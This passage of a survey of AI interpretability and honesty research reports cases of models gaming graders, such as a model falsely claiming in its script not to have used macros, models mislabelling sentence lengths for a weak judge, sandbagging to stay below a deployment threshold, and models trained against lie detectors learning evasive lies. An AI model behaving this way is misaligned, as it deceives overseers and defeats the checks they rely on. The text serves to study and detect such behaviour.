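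In another test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph confirmed that the model drew more strongly on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. The NLA's text mentioned deception only as the model wrote the number, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

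In a more troubling case, Mythos Preview was told to complete a training task without using macros (shortcuts that run a set of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. According to the NLA's text, the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead it, but none of this appeared in the model's output. Anyone could confirm that the line was false by reading the script, but the evidence for the motive comes mainly from the NLA.

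To study this kind of reasoning, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a simpler task. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's text so that even numbers brought a penalty, then used the edit to change Opus's activations, as they had in the rabbit example. Opus became much more likely to give an odd number, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This supports the NLA's account of Opus, but it is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

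### Suspicion that the model left unstated

The best-known finding is about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one run of a blackmail scenario like the one given to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about being tested. But the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model grade the NLA's description of each token. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions clearly referred to a test. By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude. The rate exceeded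 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried, though some of the differences could be due to chance. They also found a direction in the model's activations by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that didn't. Pushing the activations along this direction raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way lowered it.

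These checks make it likely that the NLA picks up a real difference, but the percentages are hard to interpret. A response is counted if any one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so rare errors add up. If the method wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. The method can also miss suspicion that the model writes down. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA's measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. On a coding benchmark, some of the measured awareness may also be the model recognising a familiar question format, which is less worrying than a model behaving well because it suspects a safety test.

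### The auditing game

Anthropic also tested whether an NLA could help an investigator find a hidden motive. The target was a model organism based on Claude Haiku 3.5 and trained partly on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. The investigator, an AI agent that could talk to the target and use various tools, succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases.

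The agent won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In successful runs, it typically got the model to behave oddly and then found descriptions that linked the behaviour to known reward model biases. Success depended on a good choice of layer, since descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the motive that connected them.

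This result is hard to interpret because the verbalizer may have drawn the study's name from its own training rather than from the activation. The researchers trained the NLA on ordinary text, but they built the verbalizer from the model organism, which had already been trained on the Oxford documents. The name is a useful clue for an investigator either way, but if it came from the verbalizer's training, it is much weaker evidence of what the model was representing at that moment.

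Other tests avoid this difficulty by applying a verbalizer to a model with a secret that the verbalizer never learnt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained only on the original models to 12 Taboo models. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of text positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's. This revealed the secret word for most of the models.

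### How much of the text is false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a judge model compare claims in the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations with the text Opus 4.6 had been reading. About 64% of claims about the general theme were right, compared with 28% of claims that named something and 24% of claims about finer details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise looking for repeated themes and distrusting single details.

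NLAs for smaller open models do worse. Lek and colleagues tested the four that Anthropic released. They gave another model only the NLA's description and asked it to choose the passage's real continuation from ten options. They also checked each claim in the description against the passage.

| Model described | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the passage |
|---|---|---|
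| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions are therefore informative but mostly unsupported. One passage stated that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text gave the man's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader could tell that the passage was about somebody's real name but would get the name wrong.

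These figures do not directly measure errors about the model's thoughts. If a model suspected that it was being tested and the passage never mentioned a test, an accurate report of that suspicion would count as unsupported. But if an NLA invents so much about the passage, where people can check it, they have little reason to trust individual claims that they can't check.

More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more accurate. In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects rose along with FVE. Other researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B, one with the normal warm start and one with deliberately false descriptions. After reinforcement learning, their FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first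 NLA's claims were plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, and only 0.7% of the second's were. Training did remove irrelevant material. When the warm start taught the verbalizer to end every description with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps.

False text can score so well partly because much of the score depends on a small part of the text. The descriptions for Gemma 3 12B usually have three paragraphs, and the last is about the most recent token. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that deleting the first two paragraphs harmed the reconstruction only a little, while deleting the last harmed it much more. A verbalizer that describes the most recent token correctly can therefore earn much of its reward even if the rest of its description is false.

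A simple remedy is to reward accuracy as well. In an experiment with Qwen 3.6 27B, a researcher also rewarded descriptions for the share of their names, numbers and quotations that appeared in the passage. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42% while FVE barely changed, so the false details weren't necessary for good reconstruction. But the added reward gives no credit for a true report of a thought that isn't written in the passage.

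Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstructor's task. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to help remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a description that rules out up and down now helps, because the noisy copy may not rule them out by itself. This change limited the growth in confabulation and kept most of the gains in usefulness, although the new reward doesn't require true claims either.

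Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy for a probe to read. In a small language model, a probe could then distinguish the verbalizer's true claims about those facts from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, up from 0.82. However, someone has to choose the facts in advance, which removes the NLA's main advantage over a probe.

### Does a translator escape the human simulator?

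An Activation Oracle is much like the reporter in the SmartVault because it learns from questions whose answers people already know and then has to answer others. Text inversion closely resembles human simulation, but uses the surrounding text instead of the footage. Like human simulation, it would pass any test in which the visible evidence is enough to give the right answer.

There is a stronger case that NLAs avoid the human simulator problem, because their reinforcement learning doesn't reward agreement with a person. Suppose two plans produce identical footage of the diamond, but the predictor represents a theft in only one. A human simulator would write the same description for both, so the reconstructor would have to give the same estimate for two different activations. The verbalizer could get a higher reward by describing them differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest for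 a similar reason that a verbalizer might report honestly even if the model it describes would not.

The descriptions have to differ, but they can be false. Like the reporters in some of the Alignment Research Center's contest entries, the verbalizer could hide the information in its choice of words, writing "the diamond is safe" for one plan and "the diamond is secure" for the other. Dingeto's private codes are a small working example of this.

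The reward may also be too coarse to make the verbalizer mention a theft. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and a single fact could easily fall within that. In one test, researchers varied the price of a can of soup in a maths problem and compared the resulting activations in three open models. Using the average activation across the variants gave a smaller error than using the NLAs' reconstructions. The NLAs for the two larger models captured some of the difference between prices, but none was accurate enough for its score to show that it had reported the right price. Some information, including the foreign concepts behind ontology mismatch, may not be expressible in words.

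A verbalizer could also learn to write what readers find plausible, although readers never score it during reinforcement learning. Its warm start trains it on Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, based only on the visible text. When two claims earn the same reconstruction reward, reinforcement learning does little to move the verbalizer away from the kind of guess it started with. In the same study of maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote descriptions from the problems alone, and the reconstructor did as well with the best of ten attempts as with the real verbalizer's text. A fluent account of a model's reasoning may therefore be a guess that any good reader could have made, even if it reconstructs the activations well.

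The Taboo results are the best evidence that NLAs can do more than this, since the secret word wasn't in the text and the verbalizer hadn't learnt it. They also suggest that if the SmartVault's owner reads "the diamond is gone" in several descriptions, that is reason to stop the plan and investigate, even though the claim may be false. But the Taboo descriptions left out the secret word at most positions, so a description that doesn't mention a theft is weak evidence that the diamond is safe.

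## Asking the model about itself

Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders are separate models that often misread the activations they describe. A simpler option is to ask the model itself, since it can draw on its own activations as it answers. This works only if the model knows the answer and gives it honestly.

### A second answer with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own misbehaviour. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists every instruction and constraint that its answer should have met, including unstated ones. It then assesses whether the answer met each one and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward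 for the original answer.

Suppose a model can't solve a programming problem, so it writes code that passes the tests without solving it. If a single reward covered both the code and the model's report on it, the model would lose whatever it had gained by cheating if it admitted what it did. With separate rewards, it keeps the reward for the code and gets another for admitting that it cheated. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where someone can turn themselves in and keep the proceeds of the crime.

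The judge of the confession can make mistakes too, so the model might learn to deceive both judges. Barak and colleagues expect the model to learn to confess honestly because that is easier than deceiving the second judge. In their example, an honest attempt at the problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time. But in an honest confession, the model can point to the line of code that games the test, which the judge can easily verify. If that convinces the judge more than half the time, training favours the honest confession.

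OpenAI tested this on a letter-writing task in which sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The researchers deliberately had a weak judge, which was bad at counting, grade both the letter and the confession. The model learnt to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted them. During the same training, the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure.

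This is a reason to think that training can favour honesty, contrary to what the impossibility theorem assumes. But it applies only if the judge can check an admission once the model has made it. A judge can check an admission about the number of words in a sentence by counting them. If the SmartVault's AI admitted to tampering that nobody could understand, a judge might find the admission no more convincing than a denial.

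### How much the model admitted

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating, ignoring instructions and making things up. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all its answers. The share of misbehaviour it left unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved, and would be about 9% if it misbehaved half the time and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. OpenAI describes the model as very likely to confess when it misbehaves, but does not state in its announcement what share of misbehaviour the model admitted on average.

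Most of the missed cases involved confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about this model's honesty, but the tests show little about a model with something to conceal, because they gave this one reasons to misbehave in its answer and no obvious reason to hide this in the confession.

In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to say outright that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where the prompt warned that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. On this test, the model failed to confess fully more often after training. In most of these cases it admitted giving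 wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

Confessions also cover only what developers think to ask about. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer every question honestly yet never mention a problem nobody had thought of.

### Which honesty techniques won

In November 2025, Anthropic ran a harder test, comparing ways to make dishonest models honest and ways to detect their lies. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* counts 32 model organisms in the study. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the results, reports that simple approaches worked best across the five test settings. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. The best way to detect lies was to show a model its own answer and ask it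 separately whether the answer was a lie, which gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

These models had learnt to lie when asked certain questions, but apparently not when asked about the lie. Anthropic's researchers took this as a sign that coherent, strategic deception doesn't arise easily. That supports the optimistic scenario, but it also means the method relies on the model lying inconsistently. A model with a lasting reason to deceive people would have the same reason to lie when asked about its first answer.

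Models that were not trained as test subjects give similar results. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* studies how Qwen3 models answer questions on censored subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. Fine-tuning on general honesty data was again among the most reliable ways to get true answers, along with showing the model a few examples first and leaving out the formatting that marks a text as a conversation with an assistant. The censored models did nearly as well as an uncensored model when asked to classify the censored models' answers.

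Training a model specifically to detect lies may add little to simply prompting it. In a 2026 study on Anthropic's research blog, Hopkins and colleagues found that their fine-tuned detectors were barely better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies than models that were only prompted. Larger prompted models often did better than the fine-tuned ones.

Another option is activation steering, which adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations as it answers. It was less effective than prompting and fine-tuning in Anthropic's comparison, but later results were better. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that a single direction raised the honesty rate on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2%, and from 46.2% to 79.4% in models that had become broadly dishonest after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In all of these results, a substantial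 share of answers remained dishonest. That may be good enough for an auditor who can ask many questions and follow up on inconsistencies, but it is far from the 95% confidence that the strong hope requires.

### Drawing out a planted secret

A model may also withhold what it knows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to use a piece of information and deny having it. Some were Taboo models, which give hints about a secret word. Others followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing it. The rest gave advice suited to a user of one gender and denied knowing the user's gender.

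The researchers then gave a smaller model the results of various techniques, along with the kind of secret to look for, and asked it to guess the secret. When they had asked the fine-tuned model for its secret directly, the most effective techniques needed no access to activations. One was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, in which the user guesses the secret. The idea is that fine-tuning had taught the model to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, and here it was writing as the user.

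Both techniques led to the right guess more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Random guessing would get the gender right half the time. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models, because their training had strongly suppressed the secret word itself. Results improved when the researchers combined these techniques with asking for the word in another language.

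The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped in most settings, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without activating its knowledge of the secret, so its activations may contain nothing to find. These tools looked much better in an earlier draft of the study because the researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models on very little besides the secret, which left unnaturally strong traces of it in their activations. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added ordinary conversations to the training data.

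These results favour asking the model over looking inside it, at least for secrets that come from a short round of fine-tuning. The researchers caution that a secret acquired over a long and varied training process might be harder to extract. An auditor who didn't know whether the model had a secret could also be misled, because a model without one may make something up to complete the sentence "My secret is:".

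### Injecting a concept

All of these methods assume that a model can report on itself accurately if it is willing to. But it might only imitate the self-descriptions people wrote in its training text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

To find a direction for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then added the result, v, to the model's activation h at one layer while it answered:

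h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the model was told that researchers might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

A correct answer isn't enough to show introspection, because a model can name an injected concept without recognising anything about its own state. If an injection makes the model more likely to write "love", it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" simply because that is now the most likely word. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly.

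Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Opus 4, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. A report of an injected thought was therefore good evidence of one, but a denial was only weak evidence that there was none. In one trial with the concept "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

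The effect depended heavily on the later stages of training. Models that had only learnt to predict text did no better than chance, because they also reported injections that hadn't happened. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusing requests had the same fault.

Lindsey also tested whether models check their earlier activations to decide what they meant to write. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had intended to write it. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant to write the word and explained why. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its internal state, as an honest report should, although Lindsey had planted the intention it reported.

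### Simpler explanations

An injection could push a model towards answering "yes" without the model detecting anything. To rule this out, Lindsey made the same injections while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, which repeats the experiment on 14 open models, argues that this control is too weak. It attributes the shifts in the models' answers to how confident they were before the injection.

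Suppose a model favours "no" by 2 logits when asked whether it notices an injected thought, and by 10 when asked a question whose answer is obviously "no". If an injection shifts both gaps by 3 logits towards "yes", only the first answer changes. Anyone who counted answers would conclude that the model had noticed the injection, although the shift was the same for both questions. Comparing logits is therefore better than comparing answers. The injected concept would also make its own name more likely, so even a correct identification might not be evidence of introspection.

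In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models couldn't reliably tell an injection from a change to the text of the prompt. The models may have detected that something was odd without being able to tell whether it was in their activations or in the prompt. Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict labels based on their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input text matched the models' predictions, so the models didn't need special access to their own activations.

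Attempts to reproduce Lindsey's result on other models have had mixed success. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no effect on that model across many layers and strengths. It also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but not identify the concept. In contrast, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues including Lindsey, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts, and concludes that no single bias of this kind could explain the detection. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) shows that fine-tuning can teach a model with only 7 billion parameters to detect and name concepts that were not in its training examples.

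Shiller (December 2026) reviewed a year of this research in *LLM Introspection* and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. He also considered whether some models fail only because they have learnt to deny having mental states. He called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, which generally undermines the case for it. Outside researchers can't examine the activations of the models most likely to be able to introspect, which belong to a few leading companies. Shiller argues that it is now up to researchers at those companies to show that their models are different.

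Honest communication depends more on whether a model has information about itself that outsiders lack than on whether this ability deserves to be called introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, makes this advantage part of its definition: introspection must be more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. The researchers asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly software picks each token. The models could appear to introspect but did not meet this stricter definition. For example, a model might guess that its temperature is high because its text looks erratic, but any reader could make the same guess.

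### What models know about themselves

Models are also poor judges of their own knowledge. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. On questions similar to those in training, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects it tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the rest. A model that would choose the same wrong answer nearly every time will therefore report high confidence in it. Such training may not help a model recognise its confident mistakes, which are the most likely to mislead someone who relies on its answers.

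Models can lack even basic facts about themselves. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that usually includes this information. They named the right family but the wrong version. They also misjudged their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on a capability index. Their estimates barely changed when Variengien let them use the web and test themselves by writing code. He suggests that models may base their view of themselves more on what people wrote about earlier models than on their own behaviour.

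A model's honest answer to a question about itself can therefore be false, and making the model more honest would not correct it.

### Written reasoning as a report

A chain of thought is less exposed to this problem because the model writes it while working towards an answer. In OpenAI's word-count task, the model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate, but it still labelled its sentences with the required numbers. Someone who read the reasoning would have known to check the labels.

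How much the reasoning reveals depends on what people want to know. Barak and colleagues used tests from OpenAI that measure how well a monitor can detect various properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether a hint or bias in the prompt influenced the answer. In many cases, a monitor that read the model's confession did worse than one that read its chain of thought, though in others the confession helped. The chain of thought can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning, so they may remain useful if future models reason in a form that people can't read.

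A model's reasoning can be informative and still leave out what drove its answer. The early experiments with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 showed this for hints and patterns in multiple-choice questions, and the problem persists in models trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), cited by Cywiński and colleagues, documents models using information they had received by accident, such as leaked test cases for a programming problem, without saying so. Claude Opus 4.6 likewise never mentioned the reward for choosing even numbers.

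The J-space experiments suggested that models need to write out long calculations but can take a hint or recognise a leaked answer without writing out any steps. A monitor is therefore more likely to catch a complicated plan than a simple bias. This is helpful because complicated plans are probably more dangerous.

An incriminating line in the reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, the chain-of-thought judge's score of 0.82 covers only lies that were evident in the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call the chain of thought a "fragile opportunity", a description that Barak and colleagues repeat. The chain of thought is useful partly because developers have mostly not rewarded models for what they write there, and it could become less useful if they did.

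## What happens when detectors are used in training

Developers with a working lie detector face the same choice they face with written reasoning. They can reserve it as an independent check on finished models, or use it in training and reward the model for passing. Reserving the detector can reveal that a model lies but does not stop the lying. Training against it might stop the lying, but might instead produce a model whose lies the detector misses, and a pass would not show which had happened.

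### What a pass is worth

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the difference with a numerical example. Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, and 10% of them work. Aligned models pass a test 90% of the time, and misaligned models fail it 90% of the time. The developer tries ideas at random and discards every model that fails. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs between five and six attempts on average to get a model that passes.

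Now suppose the developer penalises the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, so training would probably make that change and leave the chance of alignment at about 10%. He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob puts the sentence and the prize on a poster, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money.

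A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that keeping the test aside isn't always better. It starts from Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model that passes the test is aligned are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance. Training on the test might reduce the 9 to 1, so that a pass is no longer evidence of alignment. But it might also improve the odds before the test, especially if it shapes the model's values before the model is capable enough to fake a pass. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off even though the test had become useless. According to the reply, few developers could afford to discard many expensive training runs. The attempts are also not independent, since the ideas come from people who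 share the same understanding of the problem and may all be wrong for the same reason.

The chance that a model that passes the test is aligned depends heavily on how easy alignment is. If half the alignment ideas worked, as they might in Scenario 1, that chance would be 90% if the developer had kept the test out of training, and 50% if training had made the test useless.

### Why training can go either way

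Suppose an undetected lie earns a model b more than the truth would. The detector catches the lie with probability t, and a caught lie costs c. On average, the model gains b − tc by lying, so lying pays whenever

b > t × c

If a lie adds 1 to a model's reward and detection subtracts 3, lying increases the expected reward only when the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. A mediocre detector with a heavy penalty would therefore seem enough to deter lying.

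The effect of training a model against a lie detector depends on which lies the model tells. Suppose a lie gains the model 1 point of reward if the detector misses it and loses 2 points if the detector catches it. If the detector catches 70% of lies overall but only 10% of one particular kind, the average lie loses 1.1 points, while a lie of that kind gains 0.7 on average. Training then discourages most lies but reinforces that kind. The model may become honest if it never tries that kind of lie during training, but if it does, it may learn to tell such lies all the time.

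A larger penalty does not always deter lying, because detectors also flag honest answers. Suppose the detector flags a lie with probability t and the truth with probability f, and nobody checks its verdicts. If lying earns the model extra reward b and each flag carries a penalty c, the model gains by lying whenever b > (t − f) × c. If the detector flags a lie no more often than the truth, no penalty is large enough to deter that lie.

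### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this at FAR.AI. They imagined a developer with two groups of people to label replies, a cheap group that tends to prefer lies it hasn't noticed and an expensive group that can spot them. The expensive group labels 5% of the data, and the developer trains a detector on those labels. The detector then screens the rest, and an expensive labeller reviews whatever it flags. Cundy and Gleave expected developers to adopt something similar because it saves money.

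The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, the system prompt mentions that a faulty filter caused an entertainment app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up 12%. The deceptive replies are all contextual falsehoods, like those used to train the FIBS probes.

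The detector was a logistic regression probe on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers simulated the labellers, assigning a reward of 1 to the truth, 2 to a missed lie and −1 to a caught one. A missed lie therefore earns 1 more than the truth and 3 more than a caught lie, as in the example above. The simulated labellers chose a missed lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

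The researchers then trained Llama on these choices with two algorithms. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from the existing pairs of replies without generating its own.

| Algorithm | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive replies after training |
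|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate rose abruptly once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The model then lied in reply to most prompts, and the rate soon passed 85%. A model that lied indiscriminately would have lost reward at any detection rate above 33%, so these models must have found lies that the detector was unusually likely to miss. The researchers confirmed that the detector used in training missed nearly all of the lies.

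DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, and deception rose only gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between DPO and GRPO to exploration. GRPO lets a model try several replies to the same question and learn which score well, while DPO gives it one fixed pair of replies per question, which makes it hard to learn what fools the detector.

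### How far the model could drift

The remaining factor was a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With GRPO, training maximises

reward − β × D

where D measures how much the model's replies differ from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a β below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies. Many of these followed a single stilted template. As β increased, the deception rate fell towards zero.

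The penalty works only if the reference model is honest. Llama had already had some training in honesty, so the penalty had honest behavior to preserve. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models now use smaller and smaller values of β, so a penalty this strong may be impractical for them.

With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, β mattered much less. The researchers suspect that the detector missed too few lies for the reward model to learn that missed lies scored well. That is a fragile basis for honesty, because a better reward model might still learn this. When they used a reward model trained directly on the true rewards, GRPO generally produced more deception at the same detection rate. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples too, although detectors also tend to become more accurate as models grow. They found no clear trend across three Llama models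 with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

They advise using detectors that catch over 90% of relevant lies, preferring algorithms like DPO, keeping the model close to an honest reference, and keeping another monitor out of training to check for evasion. That detection rate will be hard to reach for the lies that matter most, since the best probes missed many lies on most of the models with secrets trained into them.

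Two details affect what the experiment can show about interpretability. Many of the lies from the model trained with the 57% detector still scored well above truthful replies, but below the alarm threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms. The detector also always read the original Llama's activations, even when it scored replies from the trained model, so the trained model could evade it only through the text it wrote. The results therefore don't show whether a probe on the trained model's own activations would still have worked.

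FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is less likely to defeat a probe than to defeat a monitor that reads only text. A model needs its internal representations for other work, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable, and training usually puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. FAR.AI reports "a surprising lack of optimization against probes" in follow-up experiments that trained models on tasks with checkable answers. It still considers robustness to training pressure an open question and does not think lie detectors are ready to be used to produce alignment.

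### The most forbidden technique

The objection to using interpretability in training is older than these experiments. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on the tools they use to examine that process. He argues that otherwise the tools will stop working when developers most need them.

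Byrnes thinks this is right for language models, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to catch every bad thought. He is more hopeful about a design closer to the human brain. He thinks the brain rewards people for believing that a distant friend is happy. In his account, such a system would learn beliefs and desires separately. An interpretability tool could read the beliefs and adjust the reward, but the reward would change only the desires, so it wouldn't directly train the beliefs to evade the tool. He later qualified this, adding that if the system happened to find a deception the tool didn't detect, the reward would still teach it to repeat that deception.

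In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues against a blanket ban on this research. All alignment training rewards an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, usually how an answer looks to a judge, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on activations. Some goals may also be easiest to specify using activations, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons and not because it knows someone is watching. He expects these methods to work best when a model could learn a task in either a good or a bad way, since the intervention then only has to be slightly harder to defeat than the good way is to learn. If the model can succeed only by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust.

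Nanda is more worried about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, because the model might end up with representations that no probe can read. If developers keep one probe fixed, they can probably train a new one afterwards. One reader disagreed, arguing that constantly updating the probe could make it harder to evade. Another suspected that using a probe's score only as a reward, which Nanda considers less risky, would teach the model to evade many probes at once.

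One reader of Nanda's post defended the ban, arguing that developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and those who train on the chain of thought can still check the activations. But if they train on the activations and the bad signs disappear, they have nothing left to check. Nanda replied that interpretability is a collection of tools, so if a simple probe stops working, a more complex probe or an Activation Oracle might still work.

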